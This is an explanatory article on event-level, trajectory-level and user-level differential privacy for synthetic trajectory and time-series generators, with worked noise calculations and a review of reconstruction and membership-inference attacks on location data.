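# Event-level, trajectory-level and user-level differential privacy in generators of synthetic trajectories and time series

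## What does a differential-privacy guarantee protect in sequential data?

Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on how an organisation releases information about a dataset. The release must come from a partly random procedure, and adding or removing one piece of the data may change the probability of any particular result only slightly. A reader of the release therefore learns little about whether that piece was in the dataset. The piece is called the guarantee's unit of privacy, and its size is a choice. The choice is easy in a table with one row per person, but in sequential data, such as the path of a phone through a city or a daily count of hospital patients, one person can leave hundreds of records in a meaningful order. The unit could then be a single record, a stretch of time, a whole trip or everything that one person contributed.

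The choice of privacy level matters for anyone who wants to share sequential data in synthetic form, as artificial trips or readings that resemble the real ones. An invented table of sixteen location points from three people in one day illustrates the three levels.

| Row | User | Trip | Hour | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | A1 | 8 | Elm Street |
| 2 | Ana | A1 | 9 | Station |
| 3 | Ana | A1 | 10 | Clinic |
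| 4 | Ana | A2 | 13 | Clinic |
| 5 | Ana | A2 | 14 | Market |
| 6 | Ana | A3 | 18 | Market |
| 7 | Ana | A3 | 19 | Elm Street |
| 8 | Ben | B1 | 8 | Mill Lane |
| 9 | Ben | B1 | 9 | Station |
| 10 | Ben | B1 | 10 | Office |
| 11 | Ben | B2 | 18 | Office |
| 12 | Ben | B2 | 19 | Mill Lane |
| 13 | Chloe | C1 | 9 | Harbour |
| 14 | Chloe | C1 | 10 | Station |
| 15 | Chloe | C2 | 13 | Station |
| 16 | Chloe | C2 | 14 | Harbour |

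Removing one unit from this table takes out anything from one row to seven.

| Unit | Example | Rows that disappear | Rows left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point | Ana at 10 | 3 | 15 |
| One window of four hours | Ana from 10 to 13 | 3, 4 | 14 |
| One trip | A1 | 1, 2, 3 | 13 |
| One user | Ana | 1 to 7 | 9 |

Ana visited the clinic on two different trips, so removing trip A1 still leaves her visit at 13 in the table. The four-hour window happens to include both visits, although it contains only part of each trip.

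### The definition

Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ in exactly one unit of privacy. The sixteen-row table and the nine-row table without Ana are neighbours if the unit is a user, and they are not if the unit is a point. Let M be the random procedure, usually called a mechanism, that turns a dataset into a release. In the form that Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, use for synthetic data, M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

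Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The data are fixed, and the probabilities come only from the random choices inside M. The inequality must hold for every pair of neighbours, including pairs that differ in the most unusual trip or the most active user. It also holds regardless of what an attacker already knows, even if that is every other row of the table.

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one unit can change the probability of any output. At ε = 0.1, one unit can make an output at most about 1.1 times as likely, and at ε = ln 2, at most twice as likely. In *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation*, Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010) had values such as 0.01, 0.1 or ln 3 in mind and called the choice of ε "a social question". Practice has since become much looser. Ponomareva and colleagues describe values below one as strong and values below ten as reasonable. At ε = 10, one unit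 can make an output about 22,000 times as likely, so the formal guarantee is weak, though the noise may still protect against realistic attacks.

Delta (δ) is a small allowance for outputs that break the ratio, and a guarantee with δ = 0 is called pure ε-differential privacy. The usual advice is to keep δ below one divided by the size of the dataset, which Ponomareva and colleagues measure in units of privacy. The example holds sixteen points, seven trips and three users, so its size and the limit on δ differ at each level.

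### Noise, composition and post-processing

How much randomness a mechanism needs depends on sensitivity, the most that a computed quantity f can change between neighbours:

Δf = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖, over all neighbouring D and D′.

The maximum covers all datasets that could occur, so the table alone doesn't determine it. For example, the table contains four visits to the station. If the unit is a point, adding or removing one changes this count by at most one, so Δf = 1. If the unit is a user, removing Chloe lowers the count by two, but another user could have visited fifty times. Without a contribution bound (a cap on how many records each user may contribute) or some other limit on the count, its user-level sensitivity is infinite.

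The Laplace mechanism adds noise whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, at a scale of Δf/ε. Suppose the true count is four, would be three without one particular point, and is published as five. The noise was one if the point is in the data and two if it is not. With Δf = 1, the density of the noise at z is proportional to exp(−ε|z|), so a noise value of one is exp(ε) times as likely as a value of two, which is the largest ratio the definition permits. The standard deviation of the noise for such a count is √2/ε, or about 1.4 at ε = 1 and about 14 at ε = 0.1. A standard deviation of 14 is more than three times a count of four but negligible for a count of ten thousand.

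When f returns several numbers, the Laplace mechanism measures their joint change as the sum of the absolute changes. The Gaussian mechanism uses the Euclidean length instead. Removing trip A1 lowers the counts for Elm Street, the station and the clinic by one each, a change of three by the sum and of √3, about 1.7, by the length. Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of σ · Δf, and for ε below one it is enough to set

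σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

This formula is convenient but adds somewhat more noise than necessary. For ε = ln 2 and δ = 0.05, it gives noise of about 3.66 times the sensitivity, while the tighter formula in *On Differentially Private Filtering for Event Streams* (Le Ny, 2013) gives about 2.65 times. Two systems with identical privacy parameters can therefore differ in accuracy just because one uses a tighter formula.

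Most releases involve more than one computation. Under sequential composition the costs add up: mechanisms with parameters (ε₁, δ₁), (ε₂, δ₂) and so on, run on the same data, jointly satisfy differential privacy with the sum of the epsilons and the sum of the deltas. For k runs of one mechanism, advanced composition often gives a lower total,

ε_total = √(2k ln(1/δ′)) · ε + kε(exp(ε) − 1),

at the price of a slightly larger delta, kδ + δ′. A hundred runs at ε = 0.1 cost 10 by simple addition and about 5.9 by this formula with δ′ = 0.00001.

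When computations use separate parts of the data, parallel composition limits the total privacy loss to the largest of the individual losses. Applying it to sequential data needs more care. Suppose a city publishes the number of people at each place for every hour, with Laplace noise of scale 1/ε. Each point falls in one hour, so the privacy loss for a point over the whole day's release is ε. Trip A1 appears in three hourly tables, so its loss is 3ε, and Ana's seven points fall in seven different hours, so her loss is 7ε. The hourly tables separate the data by point, but a trip or user can appear in several of them. Guerra-Balboa (2023), in *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions*, notes that the original parallel composition theorem does not generally carry over well to other definitions of neighbouring data, and provides theorems that do.

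Finally, rounding a private output, plotting it or feeding it into another program does not weaken the guarantee. Le Ny's version of this post-processing theorem requires that, once the private output is known, the later step not depend on the dataset in any other way.

### Four units of privacy

The distinction between event-level and user-level privacy goes back to 2010 work by Dwork and colleagues on continual observation, in which a system keeps publishing statistics as data arrive. They start with a website where people check themselves for symptoms of H1N1 influenza. A visitor would normally use it once, so it is enough to hide whether a single interaction occurred, which they call event-level privacy. People use a search engine repeatedly, so Dwork and colleagues ask for user-level privacy there, under which the output should look essentially the same with or without a person's entire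 history of visits, however many there are and however they mix with the visits of others.

Some statistics suit one of the two privacy levels far better than the other. A running counter of events must rise noticeably when one person causes many of them, so Dwork (2010), in *Differential Privacy in New Settings*, describes the counter's restriction to event-level privacy as inherent. User-level privacy becomes possible when each person can trigger only a few events that the counter needs to record. Dong, Luo and Yi, in *Continual Observation under User-level Differential Privacy*, trace both event-level and user-level privacy to the 2010 work and note that its user-level mechanisms had weak accuracy guarantees.

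The units are simple to define for trajectories. Each row of the table has the form (u, j, t, x), meaning that user u was at place x at time t on trip j.

Event-level privacy treats D and D′ as neighbours if removing one row from D gives D′, i.e. D′ = D \ {(u, j, t, x)}. Trajectory papers often call this location-level privacy.

Trajectory-level privacy is defined by removing every row with a given u and j. In *SoK: Can Trajectory Generation Combine Privacy and Utility?*, a review of trajectory generators, Buchholz, Abuadbba and colleagues (2024) also call it instance-level or example-level privacy, because a trip is typically one training example for a neural network.

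User-level privacy compares datasets that differ by the removal of every row belonging to a given user u. Buchholz and colleagues regard this as the original meaning of differential privacy, and guarantees for smaller units, such as single events or trajectories, as relaxations of it.

The window needs a longer definition. Kellaris, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2014), in *Differentially Private Event Sequences over Infinite Streams*, proposed w-event privacy for services that publish indefinitely, such as traffic reports, where the noise for user-level privacy would grow without limit. Their stream consists of one table per time step, with one row per user. Two streams are w-neighbouring if the tables at each step are either equal or differ by one row, and if any two steps i₁ < i₂ at which they differ satisfy

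i₂ − i₁ + 1 ≤ w.

All differences thus fit into a window of w consecutive steps anywhere in the stream. The differing rows need not belong to the same person. With w = 4, the guarantee would still apply in full if Ana's point at 10 and Chloe's point at 13 were both missing. It does not cover the simultaneous removal of all the rows that all users left in those four hours. A mechanism can reach w-event privacy by keeping the sum of the epsilons it uses within any window of w steps at or below the total ε. In the hourly example, it could use ε/4 per hour for a four-hour window.

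Miranda-Pascual, Guerra-Balboa and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Differentially Private Publication of Trajectory Data*, list further units between a point and a user. ℓ-trajectory privacy covers ℓ successive points of the same user, regardless of the time between them. Ana's two clinic visits are successive records, so ℓ = 2 covers both. A window has to be four hours long to cover them, because it must also span 11 and 12, for which no data exist. Element-level privacy groups a user's points by kind and could treat all of Ana's clinic visits as one unit.

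In time series data, a row may not belong to an individual. Schuchardt, Dalirrooyfard and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Amplification by Structured Subsampling for Deep Differentially Private Time Series Forecasting*, give the example of daily patient numbers in several hospitals over a year. They define w-event neighbours as datasets that differ in one series within w consecutive days, and w-user neighbours as datasets that differ in one series on any w days, consecutive or not. With w = 14, the event version protects one hospital stay of up to two weeks, and the user version also protects several shorter stays totalling up to 14 days. Protecting a whole sequence would hide a hospital's entire year, much more than any one patient contributed, but would still miss part of the record of a patient who had stayed in two hospitals.

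### Where the units coincide

When w = 1, the window is a single time step and w-event privacy is the same as event-level privacy. When w is the length of the whole stream, the window covers all of a user's data. In the table, this requires w = 12 (time steps 8 to 19), while w = 3 is enough to cover any single trip.

Trajectory-level and user-level privacy are the same if everyone contributes exactly one trajectory. If Ana had recorded only trip A1, removing that trip would produce the same dataset as removing Ana. When a user has several trajectories, the two guarantees differ. Group privacy, the rule that turns a guarantee for one record into a weaker one for a group, relates them. Buchholz and colleagues state that ε at trajectory level amounts to mε at user level for a user with m trajectories, so Ana, with three trips, has a user-level guarantee of 3ε. An author who reports a user-level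 guarantee by assuming one trip per user should therefore give some evidence that the data fit that assumption.

### Users and persons

That evidence is hard to produce because datasets contain identifiers, and one person can have several. OpenDP, a project that develops open-source software for differential privacy, uses taxi trips as an example. For a passenger with one account, user-level privacy is the same as person-level privacy. A passenger who opens a new account for every ride gets little more than protection of single rides, although the published guarantee has the same name and the same ε. The name of a level is also of little use without a definition of an event. OpenDP calls a ride an event, so its event-level guarantee is trajectory-level in the terms used here.

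Ponomareva and colleagues conclude that most systems protect user IDs rather than people. They consider the harm limited if the mismatch is small. For example, someone with two accounts, each protected at ε = 1, has an effective ε of about 2. Shared accounts and devices create the opposite mismatch, where one ID covers several people. Miranda-Pascual and colleagues count a car with several passengers as one user, so removing that user removes data about all of them. But a passenger who also carries a phone appears in the data under a second identifier. Information about one person can also appear in other people's records, as when the members of a family each discuss one relative's illness, an example from Ponomareva and colleagues. If five users' data contain that fact, user-level privacy gives it only the weaker guarantee that applies to a group of five.

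### Adding, removing and replacing

The examples so far formed neighbouring datasets by adding or removing a unit, but many authors replace one unit with another instead. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines both conventions for one person's data, calling the first *unbounded differential privacy* and the second *bounded differential privacy*. Neighbouring datasets differ in size under the unbounded definition but have the same size under the bounded one, which allows a mechanism to publish the size without noise. Size here means the number of units. If the unit is a user, an agency may publish without noise that the table has three users, but not that it has seven trips, because a replacement for Ana might have made only one trip.

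The convention affects how much noise is needed. Removing Ana's point at 10 lowers the clinic count by one. Moving the point to the market lowers the clinic count by one and raises the market count by one, a total change of two, so Laplace noise has to be twice as large for the same ε. The thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes a replacement as a deletion followed by an addition, so a guarantee of ε under add-or-remove gives at most 2ε under replacement. A guarantee under replacement does not imply one under add-or-remove. For example, publishing the exact number of users satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 under replacement, but violates pure ε-differential privacy for every finite ε under add-or-remove.

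A third convention, zero-out, substitutes a blank record for the missing one. Ponomareva and colleagues treat it as comparable to add-or-remove and call replacement roughly twice as strong at equal ε. The literature on sequences mixes these conventions. Dwork and colleagues replace symbols in streams of equal length to keep track of time, and may include a symbol for "nothing happened". Kellaris and colleagues add or remove a user's row at a time step. Le Ny lets a numerical signal change by at most a fixed amount at one moment. All three include a definition of event-level privacy, but an ε of 1 means something slightly different in each.

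### Generators of synthetic sequences

A synthetic-data generator learns statistical patterns from a real dataset and produces artificial records with similar patterns. A simple generator could count how often people in the table go from each place to the next, then build new trips by choosing each next place with probability proportional to those counts. A neural generator adjusts the weights of a network until its output resembles the real sequences. The artificial output of either can still reveal private information. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that generative models can memorise and reproduce details of their training data. Simple counts can also reveal what someone did. Only Ana went from the station to the clinic, so if the generator uses exact counts, a single synthetic trip containing that step would prove that somebody in the data had made it.

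A private generator adds noise before releasing anything computed from the real data, most often while the model is being fitted, as *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) notes. The mechanism M outputs noisy counts or network weights, and the sampler uses only these and fresh random numbers. Sampling is therefore post-processing, so one synthetic trip or ten million have the same ε and δ as the fitted model, for the same unit of privacy. If the model has a trajectory-level guarantee, so does the synthetic data, even if the sampler groups synthetic trips under synthetic users. This argument fails if the sampler uses the real data again, for instance to copy the list of places that people visited or to discard synthetic trips that match no real one. Buchholz and colleagues found published trajectory methods with side channels of this kind, so the stated ε values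 do not describe the privacy of the data those methods release.

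## What can still be inferred when only points or trips are protected?

Synthetic data inherit a guarantee for a single point or trip, but one person's record usually contains many of them. An attacker can infer where someone lives by combining weak evidence from many points or trips, without determining whether any particular one is in the original data. Sequential data contain plenty of such evidence.

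### Points that predict each other

Each point of a trip reveals something about the points around it, because a phone at the station at 9:00 cannot be fifty kilometres away at 9:05, and a car has to follow the road. Miranda-Pascual, Guerra-Balboa and colleagues, in *An Overview of Proposals towards the Privacy-Preserving Publication of Trajectory Data*, call this autocorrelation. They distinguish it from correlation between trajectories, which occurs when members of a household travel together or, in the extreme case, when one person repeats the same trip. Human movement is so regular that researchers in one study they cite predicted it correctly up to 93% of the time.

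Trajectories are also distinctive. In 2013 de Montjoye and co-authors found that four locations, known only from connections to phone antennas, were enough to single out 95% of users, a result cited in Buchholz and colleagues' 2024 review. The records had no names, but no noise had been added to them, so the finding does not measure how much a differentially private release leaks. It does show how little of a trajectory an event-level guarantee covers. If each point has a guarantee of ε, the four points that single someone out together have only the weaker guarantee of 4ε.

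Some private information shows up only in a pattern across many points. After a New York taxi dataset became public, a Reddit user identified practising Muslims among the drivers by comparing their breaks with the times of prayer. Any one break could have had another reason, and deleting it would have left the pattern intact.

Correlation between a person's points can make the privacy loss larger than the event-level ε. As an extreme case, suppose a city publishes hourly counts for every place with event-level privacy at ε = 0.1, and an attacker knows that Ben never goes out between 22:00 and 6:00. If Ben spends the night at Mill Lane, he adds one to each of eight hourly counts there. The privacy loss is still 0.1 for each of the eight points, but it can reach 0.8 for where he spent the night. Cao and co-authors examined the problem more generally. Miranda-Pascual and colleagues summarise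 the finding that, once an attacker uses knowledge of autocorrelation, the event-level ε no longer limits what the output reveals about whether someone was at a given place.

*PriSTE* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) protects the answers to such questions. In its setting, a user blurs each location before sending it to a service. A secret is built from elementary statements of the form "the user was at place s at time t", joined by *and*, *or* and *not*. Examples are a hospital visit at any time in the last week, or regular commuting between two addresses, from which it is easy to guess the home and the office. The measure of protection compares how probable the blurred locations are if the secret is true and if it is false, for an attacker who knows the user's mobility pattern. The computation can grow exponentially with the number of elementary statements if done directly, but *PriSTE*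 gives a method for which it grows only linearly. Cao and colleagues conclude that protection of locations and protection of such secrets can be independent, so a good value for one implies little about the other.

### One home in a hundred records

Recurring places are a simpler problem for the defender to understand and a harder one to fix. Take a mechanism that publishes every recorded location with fresh Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 200 m in each coordinate. A single noisy record of a home lands about 250 m away on average, which hides the building in most towns. An attacker who has 100 noisy records of the same home can average them. The errors largely cancel, and the standard deviation of the average is

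200 m / √100 = 20 m

in each coordinate. With 400 records it would be 10 m. The attacker must know which records belong together, but a user ID and the hour of the night usually settle that.

Most generators of synthetic trips do not publish noisy copies of individual points that could be averaged, but a person's repeated trips still accumulate in the generators' counts. Suppose a generator counts how many trips start in each cell of a fine grid and adds Laplace noise of scale 1 to each count. Each trip has one start, so this table has trajectory-level privacy at ε = 1. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If a house stands alone in its cell and its only resident has made 100 trips from there, the published count will be close to 100, while the counts for nearly all of the empty cells around it will be within a few units of zero. Synthetic trips will start at that house about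 as often as the real ones did.

The resident's 100 trips, each protected at a trajectory-level ε of 1, compose to a user-level ε of at most 100. Including this person's data can therefore make an output up to exp(100) times as likely (about 2.7 × 10^43). A given mechanism may leak far less than this bound allows, but the one in the isolated house example reaches it, because every published count of 100 or more is exactly exp(100) times as likely with the resident's trips as without them. In a cell where ten thousand other trips start, the formal ratio can be just as large, but an attacker who does not know the exact number of those other trips would hardly notice a hundred more.

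Trajectory-level privacy works much better for something that happens once. If Ana had gone to the clinic on only one trip, the guarantee would cover the way there, the stay and the way back together, and an attacker could not get around it by using the correlation between those points.

### Reconstructing protected trajectories

Buchholz, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstruction Attack on Differential Private Trajectory Protection Mechanisms*, tested how much of a noisy trajectory an attacker can recover. They started from the observation that noise leaves visible traces, such as ships that cross land or cars that zigzag between streets. They applied a protection mechanism to real trajectories and trained a neural network, RAoPT, to reconstruct the originals from the protected versions. They then ran the trained network on protected trajectories it had not seen.

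The attack targeted two mechanisms that apply their ε to single locations. CNoise adds Laplace noise to every location, while Sampling Distance and Direction (SDD) draws the distance and direction to the next location at random. The data came from 10,357 taxis in Beijing (T-Drive) and from 182 people who walked, cycled, drove and flew (GeoLife). After cleaning, T-Drive had 163,006 trajectories and GeoLife had 90,146. The results show how much closer the reconstruction was to the original than the protected version was. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any point on one path to the nearest point on the other.

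| Mechanism and event-level ε | Training data | Target data | Cut in Euclidean distance | Cut in Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDD, all values tested | T-Drive | T-Drive | over 68% | over 68% |
| CNoise, ε ≤ 1 | T-Drive | T-Drive | at least 87% | at least 87% |
| CNoise, ε = 10 | T-Drive | T-Drive | 65% | 74% |
| SDD, ε = 0.1 | GeoLife | T-Drive | about 61% | about 67% |
| SDD, ε = 0.1 | T-Drive | GeoLife | about 40% | about 61% |

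In the first three rows, the attacker has original trajectories from the same source as the target, an assumption that Buchholz and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. In the last two, the attacker needs only a public dataset and knowledge of the mechanism and its ε. In four further tests, the attacker had the wrong dataset, the wrong mechanism and the wrong ε. One of these attacks failed, and the best reduced the two distances by 66% and 68%.

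These percentages are relative, so even a large cut can leave an error of kilometres, because the noise had to cover a jump of 16.5 km, the distance a taxi travels in eleven minutes at 90 km/h. Some of the gain requires no information about the individual. At the strongest settings, CNoise pushed some points to latitudes and longitudes that do not exist, and any guess within Beijing would have been an improvement. The larger cuts at smaller ε therefore do not mean that smaller ε protects less. The SDD results are more worrying, since that mechanism adds much less distortion and its output hardly changed with ε. An attacker trained on other people's trips still removed more than half of the error for the taxis.

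In 2022 Buchholz and colleagues expected generators such as LSTM-TrajGAN, a neural network that turns real trajectories into synthetic ones, to resist reconstruction by design. By 2024 they had successfully used the reconstruction attack RAoPT against LSTM-TrajGAN.

### Why the attacks do not contradict the theorem

RAoPT uses the published trajectories and data from elsewhere, so it is post-processing, and the event-level guarantee also holds for the reconstruction. Adding or removing one location would change the probability of any reconstructed path by at most a factor of exp(ε). But the attack targets the whole path, for which the guarantee is weaker.

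Miranda-Pascual and colleagues explain the attacks differently. They argue that differential privacy assumes independent records, and that its post-processing property fails when records are correlated. Their example is a published count of trajectories that start at a given place. One person changes this count by at most one, so Laplace noise of scale 1/ε is enough for user-level privacy. But suppose the place is the home of a married couple, Alice and Bob. If Alice starts there, Bob very probably does too. An attacker trying to infer whether Alice started from home therefore expects the count to differ by two between the two cases, and can learn more about her than ε seems to allow.

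The calculation is right, but it does not reveal a hidden assumption in the theorem. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, analyse a nearly identical case, in which Ada and her son Byron both answer a survey about a genetic disease. They separate a person's status, which is a fact about the world, from the data point that the person hands over. Ada's status influences the result by two routes, through her own data point and through Byron's, so changing it can have up to twice the effect that ε allows for one data point. Changing only Ada's data point leaves Byron's as it was. In the notation of causal analysis, differential privacy guarantees

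Pr[O = o | do(Dᵢ = d)] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[O = o | do(Dᵢ = d′)],

where O is the output, Dᵢ is one data point and *do* means that someone sets this data point to a value while everything else stays the same. This holds however strongly the records depend on each other. If *do* is left out, the inequality compares the outputs an observer would expect after learning Dᵢ, and learning Dᵢ also changes what the observer believes about all the correlated records. That second inequality does require independence. Tschantz and colleagues trace the long disagreement over hidden assumptions to a confusion of the two.

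The same reasoning applies to Ana's home address, which appears in 100 of her data points. Point-level protection hides a change to any one of them, but the address can still affect the output through the other 99. Trip-level protection covers several of these points together if the address occurs more than once in a trip. User-level protection covers all of Ana's records, but her family's records can still reveal the address. Correlation between records is therefore a reason to choose a larger unit of protection, but it does not invalidate the proof for a smaller one.

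### Membership tests on generators

A generator that samples from random noise produces no counterpart to any particular real trip, which a reconstruction attack would need as its starting point. Researchers instead use membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a given record was in the training data. *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation* (Bouras, Kontopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports such attacks on four neural generators trained without differential privacy. The attacker had full access to each trained network. MoveSim and LSTM-TrajGAN include a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish real trajectories from artificial ones, and the attack checked whether it gave higher confidence scores to trajectories from the training set. DiffTraj and Diff-RNTraj are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from trajectories, and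 the attack checked whether they did so more accurately for training examples.

| Generator | Data | Members / non-members | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoveSim | GeoLife | 7,000 / 2,500 | 0.70 |
| LSTM-TrajGAN | Foursquare, New York | 2,052 / 1,027 | 0.50 |
| DiffTraj | DiDi taxis, Chengdu | 2,000 / 2,000 | 0.50 |
| Diff-RNTraj | DiDi taxis, Chengdu | 2,000 / 2,000 | 0.49 |

The AUC is the probability that the attack scores a random training trajectory higher than a random trajectory outside the training set, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. MoveSim clearly leaked information about its training data. For the other three, Bouras and colleagues conclude only that these attacks found no leakage, and they expect that others might.

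That caution is justified, partly because an average can hide serious leaks. An attack that recognises one training trajectory in fifty with certainty and guesses on the rest has an AUC of 0.51. The tests also measure whether an attacker can detect a single trajectory in the training data, rather than a person. The Foursquare dataset has 3,079 trajectories from 193 users, and the members and non-members in the LSTM-TrajGAN test also add up to 3,079. In the original LSTM-TrajGAN experiments, every user had trajectories on both sides of the split. If the 2026 test kept that split, all of its non-members were other trips by people in the training data, and no score could have shown whether a person was in that data.

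Developers have drawn much bolder conclusions from similar numbers. *Noise Matters* (2024) presents a diffusion model for urban mobility, reports that attacks identified training trajectories less than 60% of the time, and takes this as evidence of robustness. *WorldMove, a global open data for human mobility* (2025) reports success rates between 0.5 and 0.6 and concludes that the data offer strong privacy protection. But the WorldMove test trained classifiers to separate real training trajectories from synthetic ones, which measures realism. A generator that copied its training data would also score 0.5, because the classifier could not tell the copies from the originals.

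A second attack on LSTM-TrajGAN shows how much the choice of test matters. In *A Dual Perspective on Synthetic Trajectory Generators*, Cherigui, Guépin and colleagues (2026) call this generator a blurring model because it still transforms real trajectories after training. The people most at risk are therefore those whose trajectories it transforms at that stage, whether or not they were in the training set. The attack trains an imitation of the generator on similar data and measures how close the imitation's outputs usually are to its inputs. It then classifies a target trajectory as a member if any published trajectory is closer to the target than a set threshold.

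On the Foursquare data, this attack was right 88.3% of the time using only spatial distance and 98.5% of the time when it also compared the time and type of each visit. An attacker trained only on the published data did at least as well (92.5% and 98.5%), and one who knew only a quarter of the target's visits was still right more than 80% of the time. Attackers therefore did no better than guessing against LSTM-TrajGAN in the first test but were nearly always right in the second. These results are compatible because the first test concerned the training data and the second concerned the trajectories being released.

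Earlier evidence for the privacy of LSTM-TrajGAN came from trajectory-user linking, in which a classifier predicts which user produced each trajectory. The model's developers reported that accuracy fell from 94% on real trajectories to 46% on synthetic ones. Cherigui and colleagues reproduced this result but noted that the classifier had been trained only on real trajectories. When they trained it on synthetic ones, accuracy was 76%.

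### Looking for a whole user

A formal guarantee limits every membership attack, including future ones. If an attacker initially considers presence and absence equally likely, pure ε-differential privacy limits the chance of a correct guess to at most exp(ε)/(1 + exp(ε)). At a trajectory-level ε of 1, that limit is 73% for one trip. For Ana, whose three trips have a combined bound of 3, it is 95%. Testing trips one at a time can therefore understate how easily an attacker could detect a person from all their trips together.

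The clearest experiment on this difference concerns forecasting models rather than generators. In *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the next 20 values of a series from the previous 100. They used two datasets, one of electrical recordings of brain activity (EEG) and one of household electricity use. Each run used 20 people or households for training and 20 others as non-members. Cutting the series into overlapping windows produced 14,881 records per person. The attacker could query the model but not see its weights, and scored each person by multiplying the scores of that person's records.

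A standard attack on one model trained on EEG data recognised 7.41% of the training records at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. When it combined each person's records, it recognised every person in the training data in all five runs, with no false positives. For household electricity data, the share recognised rose from 2.16% of records to 48% of households. As with the home address, many weak signals about the same person add up while their errors tend to cancel.

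The perfect score needs some qualification. EEG signals differ strongly between people, and a false-positive rate of zero is much weaker evidence with 20 non-members than it would be with 20,000. In the electricity data, attacks became less successful as Johansson and colleagues increased the number of households. The attacker could also use the target's own records to build imitation models. Without those records, the attack that had found everyone found 8% of people, and the best alternative found 42%. But an attacker with only a small fraction of each person's records still did well on the EEG data. An attacker could also combine scores against a generator trained on many trips or windows per person, though the success rates may differ from those for forecasting models.

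### The dispute over the right unit

Hardly anyone who has examined these attacks defends event-level privacy for trajectories. Buchholz and colleagues strongly advise against it and attribute the success of the RAoPT attack to the choice of the unit of privacy. They generally recommend making the unit as small as possible but large enough to ensure privacy, since a larger unit needs more noise. By that rule, they consider trajectory-level privacy a promising compromise, as it protects against correlation within a trip and suits the usual way of training neural networks privately. They add that places that recur across trips, such as home and work, need special care.

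Miranda-Pascual and colleagues argue against settling for any unit smaller than the user, because all such units allow an attacker to identify people and none effectively prevents the disclosure of personal attributes. They rank user-level privacy first, followed by element-level, ℓ-trajectory and w-event privacy, and call event-level privacy unreliable. They concede that user-level privacy may reduce utility too much when publishing whole trajectories. They see some promise in element-level privacy, which groups points by kind, but know of no mechanism that provides it for trajectories.

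Much of this disagreement depends on how often each person appears in the data. The two positions coincide when each person contributes one trip, but with a hundred trips per person, protection depends mostly on the special care that Buchholz and colleagues ask for, and readers cannot tell from a trajectory-level ε whether anyone has taken it. The ordinary promise to participants also concerns the person rather than the trip. Buchholz and colleagues describe the central idea of differential privacy as plausible deniability about taking part, and a guarantee for each trip does not give that to someone with a hundred trips. Miranda-Pascual and colleagues therefore have the better argument about what the guarantee means. The case for trajectory-level privacy has to rest on its smaller loss of utility, or on data in which people contribute only a trip or two.

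Even user-level privacy leaves some inferences open. Miranda-Pascual and colleagues describe a district where 10% of a city's population lives but which, according to the released data, is home to 70% of the people whose trajectories stop at the hospital. People may conclude that the district has a health problem, and anyone who lives there may suffer as a result. User-level privacy is not meant to prevent this inference at any ε, because removing any one patient would leave the 70% almost unchanged.

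## How much more noise does a larger unit require?

Protecting whole trips or people stops attacks that succeed when only single points are protected, but it requires more noise. In a table of counts, Laplace noise grows in proportion to the sensitivity.

In a hypothetical city, 10,000 phone users each record 100 trips of 50 points, or 50 million points in all. An agency divides the city into 2,500 cells, counts the points in each and adds Laplace noise to every count. A generator could then place synthetic points in proportion to the noisy counts. No trip can have more than 50 points and no user more than 100 trips, limits the agency would have to enforce in practice.

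Removing one point lowers one count by one, so the sensitivity is 1. Removing a trip removes 50 points, so the sensitivity is 50, because the absolute changes in the counts add up to 50 whether the points lie in one cell or in fifty. Removing a user removes 100 × 50 = 5,000 points, which raises the sensitivity to 5,000. The table shows the noise at each level for ε = 1, in absolute terms and as a share of the mean count.

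| Unit | Noise scale | Standard deviation | Share of mean, 2,500 cells | Share of mean, 250,000 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point | 1 | 1.4 | 0.007% | 0.7% |
| One trip | 50 | 71 | 0.35% | 35% |
| One user | 5,000 | 7,071 | 35% | 3,500% |

Protecting a window of ten time steps, as in w-event privacy, would require a noise scale of 10, since the datasets may differ by one point at each step.

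The last column shows what happens on a finer grid. If the city is 50 km across, going from 2,500 to 250,000 cells shrinks each cell from 1 km to 100 m across. A user still has 5,000 points, so the noise stays the same, but the mean count drops from 20,000 to 200. With user-level noise, the coarse map can still separate busy districts from quiet ones, while the fine map is useless. When all units have the same size, the ratio of noise to mean count has a simple form,

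√2 · C / (ε · N),

where C is the number of cells and N the number of units in the dataset. The fine grid has 25 cells for every user but only one for every four trips.

Noise also adds points to empty cells. A generator cannot sample from negative counts, so suppose it sets them to zero. At a user-level ε of 1, an empty cell then receives 2,500 false points on average. Across the fine grid, noise adds at least 600 million false points to the 50 million real ones, however the real points are distributed, so more than 90% of the synthetic points would come from noise.

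### Group privacy

Group privacy gives the same result for the Laplace mechanism without a new sensitivity calculation. Noise of scale 50 gives a trip-level ε of 1, so the user-level ε for a user with 100 trips can be as high as 100. To reduce the user-level ε to 1, the agency has to multiply the noise scale by 100, which again gives 5,000.

Delta makes the conversion harder. Let D₀ and Dₖ differ in k records, and remove these records one at a time to get the datasets D₁, D₂ and so on in between. Each step allows a factor of exp(ε) and an extra δ, and the next step multiplies the probability that remains. After two steps,

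Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ exp(2ε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + exp(ε) · δ + δ.

After k steps, the factor is exp(kε) and the deltas form a geometric series. A record-level guarantee of (ε, δ) therefore becomes, for a group of k records,

(kε, δ · (exp(kε) − 1) / (exp(ε) − 1)).

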